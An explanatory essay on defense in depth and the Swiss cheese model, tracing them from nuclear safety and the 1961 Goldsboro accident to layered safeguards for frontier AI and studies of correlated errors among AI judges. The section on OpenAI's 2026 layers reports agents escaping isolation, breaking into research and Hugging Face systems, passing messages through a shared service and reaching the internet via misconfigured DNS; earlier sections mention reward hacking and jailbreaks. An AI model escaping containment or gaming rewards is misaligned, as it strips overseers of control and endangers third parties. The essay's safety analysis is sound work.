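# Defense in Depth and the Swiss Cheese Model for Frontier AI Safety

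## What defense in depth and the Swiss cheese model say

Defense in depth is the practice of using several safeguards against the same harm, so that safety does not rest on any one of them. The Swiss cheese model describes how accidents get past such safeguards. It represents each safeguard, or layer, as a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in successive slices line up. Nuclear engineers adopted defense in depth in the 1950s, and the British psychologist James Reason developed the Swiss cheese model between the late 1980s and 2000. Both ideas have since spread to aviation, medicine and computer security, and more recently to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. In all these fields, the benefit depends on the layers not all failing together, an assumption that is easy to overlook.

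### The rule in reactor safety

The term "defense in depth" comes from the trench warfare of the First World War, when armies built several lines of defense so that losing the front line would not mean losing the battle. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2016), which licenses civilian reactors, recounts that its predecessor agency applied the idea to nuclear power in a 1957 report on reactor accidents. According to that report, even if a series of failures destroyed a reactor core, two more lines of defense would have to fail before the public was in danger.

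The NRC's glossary entry *Defense in depth* gives the current official wording. Because people make mistakes and equipment breaks, it calls for designers to provide several independent, redundant layers so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon." Its examples are access controls, physical barriers and emergency response.

An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency turned this into five levels in 1996. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, use them as a starting point for thinking about AI. In outline the levels are:

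1. Prevent faults, through cautious design and careful construction and operation.
2. Detect deviations from normal operation and correct them, through monitoring and control systems.
3. Keep the accidents that designers planned for from getting out of hand, through safety systems such as emergency cooling.
4. Limit a severe accident once it is under way, above all by keeping radioactive material inside the containment building.
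5. Reduce the harm from a release, through emergency response outside the plant.

Each level is there in case the levels above it fail. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, note that people have not always used or defined "defense in depth" consistently, and some agencies use two levels, prevention and mitigation, instead of five.

### Goldsboro, 1961

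Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a US Air Force B-52 bomber leaked fuel, went into a spin and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two 3.8-megaton hydrogen bombs fell out. One landed by parachute almost undamaged, and investigators found that nearly its whole firing sequence had run.

Ee and colleagues count four safety mechanisms in that bomb. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, and the last one held. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) quotes a 1987 review that describes what happened in enough detail to follow. The review was by Sandia National Laboratories, which did the safety engineering for American warheads.

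The bomb could not generate electric power until a pin was pulled out horizontally, which the crew could do from the cockpit with a lanyard. As the aircraft broke up, the weapons bay twisted far enough to pull the pin without them. The bomb then fell out of the bay, which set off a small pulse generator, as it would in a deliberate attack. The pulse started a battery and a timer. A pressure switch closed once the bomb had fallen a certain distance, as designed. The timer ran its full 42 seconds and turned on a high-voltage battery. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch in its nose sent the signal to fire.

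Only the arm/safe switch remained. It turned to "arm" on a 28-volt signal that the crew controlled, and it was still at "safe". The capacitors that set off the detonators had therefore never charged, and there was no explosion.

Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in a since-declassified 1969 memo that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a catastrophe (KVPR, 2013). Jones also found it credible that a short circuit during a mid-air break-up could have turned the switch to "arm", and Sandia's engineers knew of about thirty incidents in which such switches had operated by accident. In the other Goldsboro bomb, which hit the ground without its parachute open, the impact rotated the switch's indicator to "arm", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).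 That bomb was not close to detonating, because the impact also wrecked the switch's contacts and the bomb's timer had not run down.

In a 1958 paper later published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation in this new class of weapon a "negligible factor", citing its "four separate control mechanisms". At Goldsboro, however, a single event released the bomb, pulled the pin and might well have supplied the stray current too.

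### Redundancy, diversity and independence

Nuclear engineers ask three things of a set of layers, and the accident helps to tell them apart.

*Redundancy* means having more than one layer, so that a backup exists when something fails. The Goldsboro bomb had plenty of it.

*Diversity* means that the layers are of different kinds. A plant might have one electric pump and one steam-driven pump, or buy its equipment from two manufacturers in case one design has an undiscovered flaw. The bomb's safeguards were also fairly diverse, since a mechanical pin, a pressure switch, a timer and an electrical switch work on different principles.

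*Independence* means that knowing one layer has failed does not change the probability that another fails. The bomb's layers were not independent. Engineers call a single event or weakness that disables several layers at once a *common cause*, and the break-up of the aircraft was one. It defeated the pressure switch and the timer even though both worked as designed. They checked whether the bomb was falling as it would after a deliberate release, and a bomb that tumbles out of a disintegrating aircraft can pass that check.

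Diversity often makes defenses independent, but does not guarantee it. Ee and colleagues give the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where the 2011 tsunami disabled emergency generators and several backup batteries together. Generators and batteries are very different machines, but these were all vulnerable to seawater. Waterproofing some of the equipment or moving it to higher ground would have remedied this.

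Improving a layer does not necessarily make it independent of the others. Sandia had a modified arm/safe switch that was meant to keep the bomb's low-voltage battery dead while the switch was set to "safe". A few weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed in California carrying bombs with the new switch, and the battery in one of them came on anyway. A short circuit in a cable had probably let current bypass the switch.

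### Reason's picture of an accident

Reason studied everyday slips, such as spooning cat food into a teapot, before he turned to accidents. By the late 1980s, official inquiries into disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were tracing causes well beyond the person at the controls, and Reason wanted a way to draw this. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) dates the first sketch, made on a paper napkin in a pub, to an evening in 1987. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew a row of overlapping planes and Reason added the holes, so the Swiss cheese model descends directly from defense in depth.

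The version in Reason's 1990 book *Human Error* has five planes, which represent senior decision-makers, line management, the preconditions for safe work (trained operators, working equipment), the productive work itself, and the defenses. Only the last is a safeguard in the nuclear engineer's sense. Rob Lee, an air safety investigator, later suggested the cheese image, which became famous through a simplified drawing that Reason published for doctors in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000. In that drawing every slice is a safeguard. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US government's agency for healthcare quality, illustrates this with surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices might be a convention for marking left and right on scans, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a check of the record and the mark in the operating room.

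Real holes differ from those in cheese, as Reason (2000), in *Human error*, points out, because they keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. Harm comes when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. Reason gives two sources for the holes, and holds that nearly all accidents involve both:

- *Active failures* are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a nurse who picks up the wrong drug.
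- *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that designers, builders, managers or regulators left behind through earlier decisions. They can lie dormant for years.

Reason first wrote of latent "errors", but dropped the word on Wreathall's advice because a decision can leave a weakness without being a mistake. At Goldsboro, for example, the military had approved the modified switch in January 1960, a year before the crash, but nobody had yet installed it in these two bombs. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target for safety work because people can look for them in advance, whereas it is hard to predict who will slip and when.

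Defense in depth is a design rule for whoever builds the system. The Swiss cheese model describes how accidents happen, and it is most naturally used by investigators after an accident, for example to find out why only three of the five levels in a plant's design worked. Unlike the rule, the 1990 version of the model also shows how a senior management decision, such as cutting maintenance or training, can weaken several defenses at once, which makes management a possible common cause of their failure. The 2000 drawing leaves out the planes for management, so a reader who knows only that version could easily assume that the holes are unrelated and due to bad luck.

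### Objections from safety science

Several critics find the picture too vague to use. It does not specify what a hole is in a real organization or why holes in different slices should line up. Practitioners have to decide for themselves, and there is some evidence that they decide differently. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey by Thomas Perneger of health professionals who were comfortable with the model. Most knew that a slice represented a barrier and a hole represented a failure. Only about half read the arrow through the holes as the path to an accident, and only 30 percent recognized an active error as one of the holes. When asked how to make the system safer, most chose to mend a hole and few chose to add a barrier.

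Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the model, but said he had never meant it as a scientific model of that sort and cared more about whether people found it useful. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it along the same lines, as a drawing loose enough for engineers, managers and regulators to share. That is a fair defense of a teaching aid, but it is not much help to someone who has to decide how much protection a fourth layer would add to three.

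A related criticism is that the picture is static. *Pure reason*, an otherwise respectful appraisal in the New Zealand safety magazine *Safeguard*, objects that it shows the holes at the moment of the accident but little of the slow erosion that made them. Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at one of the slices, which suggests he saw this gap himself.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, goes further and rejects the model as a new version of the domino theory. H. W. Heinrich published that theory in 1931, and it describes an injury as the last in a row of falling dominoes that starts with a person's ancestry and social environment. Leveson instead treats accidents as failures of control over a whole system, and she thinks that describing them as chains of failed barriers hides their systemic causes. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she adds that the cheese model assumes that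 the barriers are independent and that the holes line up partly by chance.

The sociologist Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, answers that the comparison with dominoes gets the logic backwards. One falling domino is enough to bring down the next, but when one barrier fails, the next normally holds, so each failure is necessary for the accident and none is sufficient. Hopkins also points out that Reason traced human error back to the organization, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that he ignored systemic causes. Hopkins seems right on both points, although *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) still groups the domino and Swiss cheese models together as chains of events.

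Hopkins grants in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent, and that sometimes the collapse of one brings down the rest, but he does not count this against the model. He argues that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, often because of a few organizational causes, rather than through wildly improbable coincidences. This answers Leveson's criticism of Reason, but it does not support reading the slices as separate chances to prevent an accident.

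Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that extra safeguards can cause accidents in a system that is complex enough and whose parts affect one another quickly. Each safety device is one more part that can break, and it adds connections that nobody fully foresees. One of Perrow's cases is the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, where a metal plate added for safety came loose in 1966, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt. Goldsboro is a smaller example. The pin was a safeguard and the lanyard was there so that the crew could operate it, but according to the National Security Archive, the lanyard pulled the pin out.

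Reason partly accepted this. In a 1988 paper, he supposed that a more complex system can hold more latent weaknesses, but also that a simple system with poor defenses is more vulnerable than a complex one with good defenses. Both can be true, so counting layers can't show whether a particular extra layer helps. That depends on which failures it catches and what it disrupts in the rest of the system.

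### Frontier AI models and RLHF

The frontier models behind chatbots are very large neural networks. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which gives it broad abilities but no particular tendency to be helpful or to refuse dangerous requests. Much of that tendency comes from further training, for which a standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. The developers train a second network to predict those judgments, then adjust the model so that its answers score highly with that network. If the raters prefer refusals over answers that explain how to make a weapon, the model becomes more likely to refuse.

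The result is a learned tendency that nobody can read off the network the way an engineer reads a wiring diagram. This is one reason reactor safety practice does not fully transfer to AI. Ee and colleagues observe that engineers can estimate how often hardware will break, but software failures stem from the system as a whole and their rate is much harder to estimate. A backup copy of a model is also less useful than a backup pump. Pumps wear out at different times, while copies of a model have learned the same behavior and will tend to make the same mistakes.

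## Why AI developers are told not to rely on one safeguard, and what the layers are

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its future models could help people carry out cyberattacks. According to Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025), the company wrote that developers "cannot rely on any single category of safeguards". It said that neither restricting what a model knows nor admitting only vetted users would be enough alone. Researchers had been giving similar advice since at least 2021, although they did not all mean the same thing by a layer.

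### Four kinds of protection

An early version came as a research agenda for machine learning (ML). Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided the work into four areas:

- *Robustness* means that a model keeps working properly in unusual situations and when someone is trying to trick it.
- *Monitoring* means that people can detect misuse, discover abilities they did not expect, and tell when to override the model.
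- *Alignment* means that a model pursues what people want, even where that is hard to specify or measure.
- *Systemic safety* concerns the model's surroundings, such as the security of the software it runs on and the quality of decisions in the institutions that control it.

A footnote uses a wet floor to explain how these differ. The risk from a hazard is the product of how common it is, how exposed people are to it and how badly it hurts them. A fan that dries the floor makes the hazard rarer (systemic safety). A warning sign reduces exposure if people heed it (monitoring). Young adults are less likely than the elderly to be badly hurt by a fall (robustness). The footnote has no wet-floor example for alignment, which makes the system itself less hazardous, but one might be a floor that isn't slippery when wet.

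The Swiss cheese figure near the end of the paper shows the research areas as successive layers of protection. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "highly simplified". The reasoning behind it is that even a model with well-chosen objectives could go wrong in a situation unlike its training, an attacker could trick it or break into the computer it runs on, and people would still need to watch for misuse.

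The slices here are fields of research, so the model is applied more loosely than in hospitals or reactor design. Research protects people only once someone builds a safeguard from it, and four fields may not produce four safeguards against the same harm. An appendix divides the areas into twelve problems and lists the hazards and risks each would reduce. Six of the twelve help against adversaries and deception, and they come from all four areas. Only five help directly with near-term risks to institutions and society, all of them from alignment and systemic safety. A developer working on everything in the figure could therefore be well protected against one danger and poorly protected against another.

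### The case against relying on RLHF

By 2023, RLHF was the main method for making chatbots safe to release. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) examined what RLHF could not do, taking its three steps in turn because each can go wrong even if the others work.

The first is collecting human judgments. In one cited experiment, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images as it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Better camera views might fix this, but other errors are harder to remove. In another study, people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

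The reward model comes next. It is a network that predicts those judgments only approximately, so training the main model to score highly can reward it for exploiting the errors. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that got a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. That score was not learned from human raters, but the researchers warn that a learned score can also have errors to exploit.

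Finally, the trained model can fail even if the raters and the reward model were right about every answer in training, because it will receive requests that training did not include. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its restrictions, were already common in 2023, and RLHF had not made models robust to them.

Casper and colleagues call some of these problems tractable, meaning that better RLHF could address them, and others fundamental, meaning that any method that overcame them would no longer be RLHF. They admit that the line between the two is blurry. They count people's inability to judge answers to very difficult questions as fundamental. To handle fundamental problems, a developer has to avoid RLHF or compensate with other safety measures.

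The measures they propose include adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad behavior and train the model on them. Anomaly detection flags unusual inputs. Evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities and behavior, and interpretability research studies how the network produces its answers internally. Casper and colleagues also compare such a combination to slices of Swiss cheese, but they warn that many of RLHF's problems are not unique to RLHF, so it may be hard to find other methods whose failures are uncorrelated with its own.

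Their examples show why. People who can't spot a flaw when they rate an answer may well miss it when they grade a safety test. This part of the argument has become stronger as models have improved since 2023, because better models produce more work that people find hard to check.

### Looking for missing layers

A company that accepts the need for several safeguards still has to find out which ones it lacks. Ee and colleagues want it to cover many parts of the system and many risks (breadth), each in several ways (depth). They borrow three methods from cybersecurity for finding gaps.

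The *functional* approach starts from the kinds of work an organization must do. It uses a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which groups this work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The approach helps identify protections that work against many threats at once, including unforeseen ones. It is less useful for showing which activities matter most or whether a particular threat is covered. It also needs a detailed catalog of specific measures. NIST has one for ordinary computer security, with about a thousand measures, but in 2023 there was no equivalent for frontier models.

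In the *lifecycle* approach, developers go through each stage in order, from design and training to release and use, and identify the safety work that belongs there. This encourages them to deal with problems early, before they have built a system around them. But the approach can miss work that belongs to no particular stage, such as guarding against a disloyal employee, and it does not cover what people outside the company do.

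In the *threat-based* approach, a developer builds a database of the methods that attackers use or could use, and prepares a defense against each. Ee and colleagues want it to cover both attacks on a model and attacks that use a model against other targets. They recommend restricting access to the database because it would also be useful to attackers. The approach does not address accidents.

Ee and colleagues tried the first two on the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. They found three large gaps:

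- practices within the company that support a culture of managing risk;
- a review before release that depends on the results of risk assessments;
- monitoring and incident response after release.

The second gap is easy to overlook because the companies had promised to test their models before release. But testing prevents harm only if a bad result can delay or change the release.

Layering has since become standard advice. The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, endorsed it in 2025 and 2026. The 2026 edition notes that people can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and that combining several safeguards makes a system more robust.

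### OpenAI's layers in 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is a fairly complete example of current practice. The fullest press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four layers. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks that the model can reach. Blocking safeguards stop dangerous requests and actions, often using classifiers, which are programs that sort them into dangerous and harmless. The last layer is monitoring, with people and automatic systems ready to intervene.

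OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages, and a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated computing environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
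| External deployment | Use by the public and other organizations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI tightened these rules after a failure in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and OpenAI had separated them from one another and from the internet. Both separations failed because of an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents left messages for each other by writing files to the service, and it gave them a route to the internet. The service was a common cause of both failures, as the break-up of the aircraft was at Goldsboro.

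OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain a highly capable model. Given the current state of research, it does not trust alignment alone either, especially in a model still in training. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, behind three barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Monitors also track everything frontier research models do.

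On 20 September an agent still got past the barriers. While working on a training task that involved searching for information, it sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS service (the system that matches internet names to addresses). The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. This is how layers are supposed to work, with monitoring catching what isolation let through. But 日本時事新聞 reports that it took two and a half hours to stop the work, which would have been far too long if the agent had been doing something dangerous. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

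The November account describes a faster way to stop a model. If a model reaches the internet, the system now alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. Staff can also use a central system called Control Room to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. Control Room acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program. If Control Room breaks down, the frontier research models stop too.

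Internal deployment removes much of this containment. Employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment, in part by replaying records of employees' coding sessions and observing how it behaves. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. Monitoring is easier when a model that intends to cheat on a task writes out that intention in its reasoning. The classifiers meant to prevent help with cyberattacks and biological weapons are the same as in the public version.

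Public release brings in users who want to misuse the model. OpenAI therefore runs more tests, including automated attacks, and has outside parties test its most capable models. After release, AI agents and human investigators look for misuse across many accounts, which can reveal patterns not visible in any one conversation. OpenAI limits some of the most sensitive abilities in cybersecurity and biology to vetted specialists.

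OpenAI says it investigates safeguard failures even when no one is harmed, and that any employee can propose making an incident public. This resembles Reason's advice to look for latent conditions before they contribute to an accident.

On paper, OpenAI has filled at least two of the gaps that Ee and colleagues found in 2023, with a review that can hold back a model and monitoring and incident response. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) gives some evidence that the review matters in practice, since OpenAI delayed models including GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. How well the layers contain OpenAI's agents is in dispute. On the day it published that article, EconoTimes also reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments.

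### What counts as a layer

Lists like OpenAI's mix very different things, which makes it easy to count too many layers. A simple test is whether one safeguard could still stop the harm if the other had already failed.

A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests with RLHF and then add adversarial training. Both methods adjust the same weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behavior. When a user asks for help with a weapon, the developer runs the model once and gets one answer. If that answer contains the instructions, the adversarial training can't block it, because it only affects the weights that produced the answer. The two methods together are therefore a single layer with smaller holes. Someone who obtains the weights can also undo both methods with the same retraining.

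Adversarial training is worth using alongside RLHF because it may make the model refuse a request that it would have answered after RLHF alone. In a sense, then, it does catch failures of RLHF, but only during development. Once the model is in use, it either answers a request or refuses it, and neither method provides a second check if that response is wrong, so the two together count as one layer.

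Now suppose the developer adds a filter, a separate classifier that checks each answer before the user receives it. The filter can block the instructions if the model writes them, and the model can refuse to write them if the filter is broken or misses such answers. The filter is therefore a second layer, and would be even if the developer had built it from the same kind of network as the model.

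However, a filter that checks answers to users is a layer of defense against only some harms. It doesn't stop an agent from damaging a computer system before it writes an answer. It also doesn't help if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter. Safety then depends on the protections against theft, and counting the safeguards around the chatbot would reveal little about them.

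The same question is useful for safeguards that don't block anything themselves. An evaluation is a layer if a bad result can hold back the release, a link that Ee and colleagues found missing in 2023. Monitoring is a layer if a person or an automated system can act on an alarm before the harm is done. By that standard, OpenAI's monitors in September were a layer against a slow leak but a weak one against a quick attack. The monitors may also depend partly on another layer, if they work best on models that write out their intentions.

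Passing the test shows that a safeguard could stop a harm after another safeguard has failed, but not how often it would. Some developers have started to estimate the risk that remains after all their safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that these estimates consider how well the safeguards work both individually and together. To estimate how well they work together, a developer needs to know how often a filter misses the answers that the model should have refused to write.

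## Independence between layers: the arithmetic and the measurements

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail at once. If the failures are independent, harm occurs in one in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all ten safeguards always fail together, harm occurs in 10 percent of cases, a billion times as often, and nine of the safeguards add nothing.

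### The formula for two layers

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of dangerous cases that two layers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same cases. The joint failure rate is then

P(both fail) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁·p₂ is the rate under independence, and the rest is what the correlation adds. If each layer misses 10 percent of cases, the square root is 0.09, which gives:

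| Correlation (ρ) | Both layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint failure rate. At 0.5, the second layer stops a little under half of what the first lets through, compared with 90 percent under independence. If each layer tends to catch what the other misses, the correlation is negative and the joint failure rate is below 1 percent.

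With more than two layers, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the layers fail together. Suppose that a common cause, such as the software service that defeated two of OpenAI's barriers in July, has a 1 percent chance of disabling every layer, and that otherwise each layer fails independently 10 percent of the time. Two layers then fail together in 2 percent of cases, three in 1.1 percent and ten in just over 1 percent. Adding more layers cannot bring the rate below 1 percent. The correlation between any two of these layers is only about 0.08, so a developer who tested them in pairs might well conclude that they were almost independent. With ten layers, assuming independence would understate the risk that all of them fail by a factor of tens of millions.

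### Cases that are hard for every layer

Layers can fail together even if different people built them and nothing disables them jointly. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why. It studies a method for critical software such as flight control, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the answer that most of the programs give.

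Eckhardt and Lee define an input's difficulty as the share of all possible programmers whose program would get it wrong. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail on an input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this probability is p² plus the variance of the difficulty, where p is the average failure rate. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

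The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose that each layer misses 5 percent of the easy cases, which make up 80 percent of the total, and 30 percent of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 10 percent overall. If misses are independent within each group, two layers both miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.3², or 2 percent, of the cases, rather than the 1 percent expected if they were independent overall. The gap grows quickly as layers are added, and ten such layers all miss about one case in 850,000, some 12,000 times as often as in Dung and Mai's independent example.

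A second layer helps much more if different cases are hard for it than for the first. Suppose it misses only 5 percent of the cases that are hard for the first layer and 11.25 percent of the others. It still misses 10 percent overall, but only 0.75 percent of cases get past both layers. This is the arithmetical case for diverse layers, and applying it requires knowing which cases each layer misses as well as how many.

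Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they tried plausible values. In one example, programs failed twice in 10,000 runs on average. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with varying difficulty, reaching that rate took seventeen programs.

Nancy Leveson, who later criticized the Swiss cheese model for assuming independent barriers, tested that assumption in software with John Knight. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests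 before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23, including those six, passed more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, while about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one programmer overlooked the same case. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Using programmers from two universities did not help, since the common faults found in the preliminary analysis all affected programs from both.

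Knight and Leveson had studied one small problem, and most of their programmers had little professional experience. They therefore claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures implied, not that it was useless. Some of the method's supporters still objected, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing these critics of misdescribing their work.

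Showing that failures are independent is much harder than showing that they are not. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need. To be 95 percent confident that the ten layers in Dung and Mai's example fail together no more than once in ten billion cases, a developer would need about 30 billion representative tests with no joint failures.

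### A rule layer and four AI judges

Developers of AI agents often use a second language model as a judge to check actions before the agent carries them out. They can also use fixed rules that match dangerous patterns in a command's text. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested one rule layer and four judges on 1,119 labeled agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards.

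Two results show the contrast. Both judges in the first row are Claude models from Anthropic, and one of them is also the judge in the second row.

| Pair | Missed by each | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

By the formula above, the correlation between the two judges was about 0.43.

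Yang converts such results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers of the same quality that would have the same joint failure rate. For the two judges, this is the power to which 0.105 must be raised to give 0.052, or 1.32, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. When layers have different miss rates, the calculation uses their geometric mean, which gives 2.06 for the rule layer and judge. This is slightly more than two, but the difference is a single case, with seven joint misses instead of the eight that independence would predict.

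Other pairs followed the same pattern. Any two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rule layer paired with any judge was worth between 1.8 and 2.1. Yang also tried a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it shared misses with the American judges about as much as the Anthropic models did with each other.

The rule layer missed more cases on its own than three of the four judges, so a developer who chose layers by accuracy might have left it out. Yet it was more useful than a fourth judge. Yang counted the new catches for each of the four ways of starting with three judges. The rule layer caught 86 cases in total that the three had missed, while the remaining judge caught 22. (This count treats passing an action to a person for review as a miss. If review counts as a catch, the totals are 31 and 21.)

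A layer could also become more accurate without improving the combined system. Yang added rules for cloud computing that cut the rule layer's own misses by 20 percent, but the judges already caught all the extra cases. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* discusses a similar trade-off in ordinary programs, where debugging increases reliability but may reduce diversity.

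Yang detected no correlation between the failures of rules and judges, but could not establish that they fail independently. Yang planned to accept independence if the odds of one layer missing a case changed by less than a factor of two when the other missed it. None of the four pairs met this standard, and three had too few joint misses to meet it even if the layers had been perfectly independent. All four pairs passed a looser test, but Yang discarded it because two clearly correlated judges also passed.

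There is also some evidence against independence. On 558 risky pieces of code collected by another team, the overlap between the rule layer's errors and the judges' was about midway between independence and complete overlap. Independence alone is also not enough. On one of Yang's three original sets of actions, the rule layer missed 53 percent of the actions it should have blocked, so even with independent errors, it would let through about half of what a judge missed.

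### Errors shared by models from different makers

Other language models also tend to make the same mistakes, as Yang's judges did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that more than 350 models gave to multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On another, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

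These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the rate at which two safeguards fail together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) used a measure that also corrects for the agreement expected by chance between two accurate models. Among 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even though the paper compared only models from different developers. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly.

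Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The rate of unanimous error matters most where any one judge can block an action, because a harmful action then gets through only if every judge misses it.

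Kohli also estimates how many independent votes the panel was equivalent to. The standard formula is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is now the average correlation between pairs of judges. With the measured correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The formula measures how much information the votes contain, so the result is not directly comparable with Yang's number of layers.

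The newest models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. Adding five smaller, less accurate models raised this to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for the three best models.

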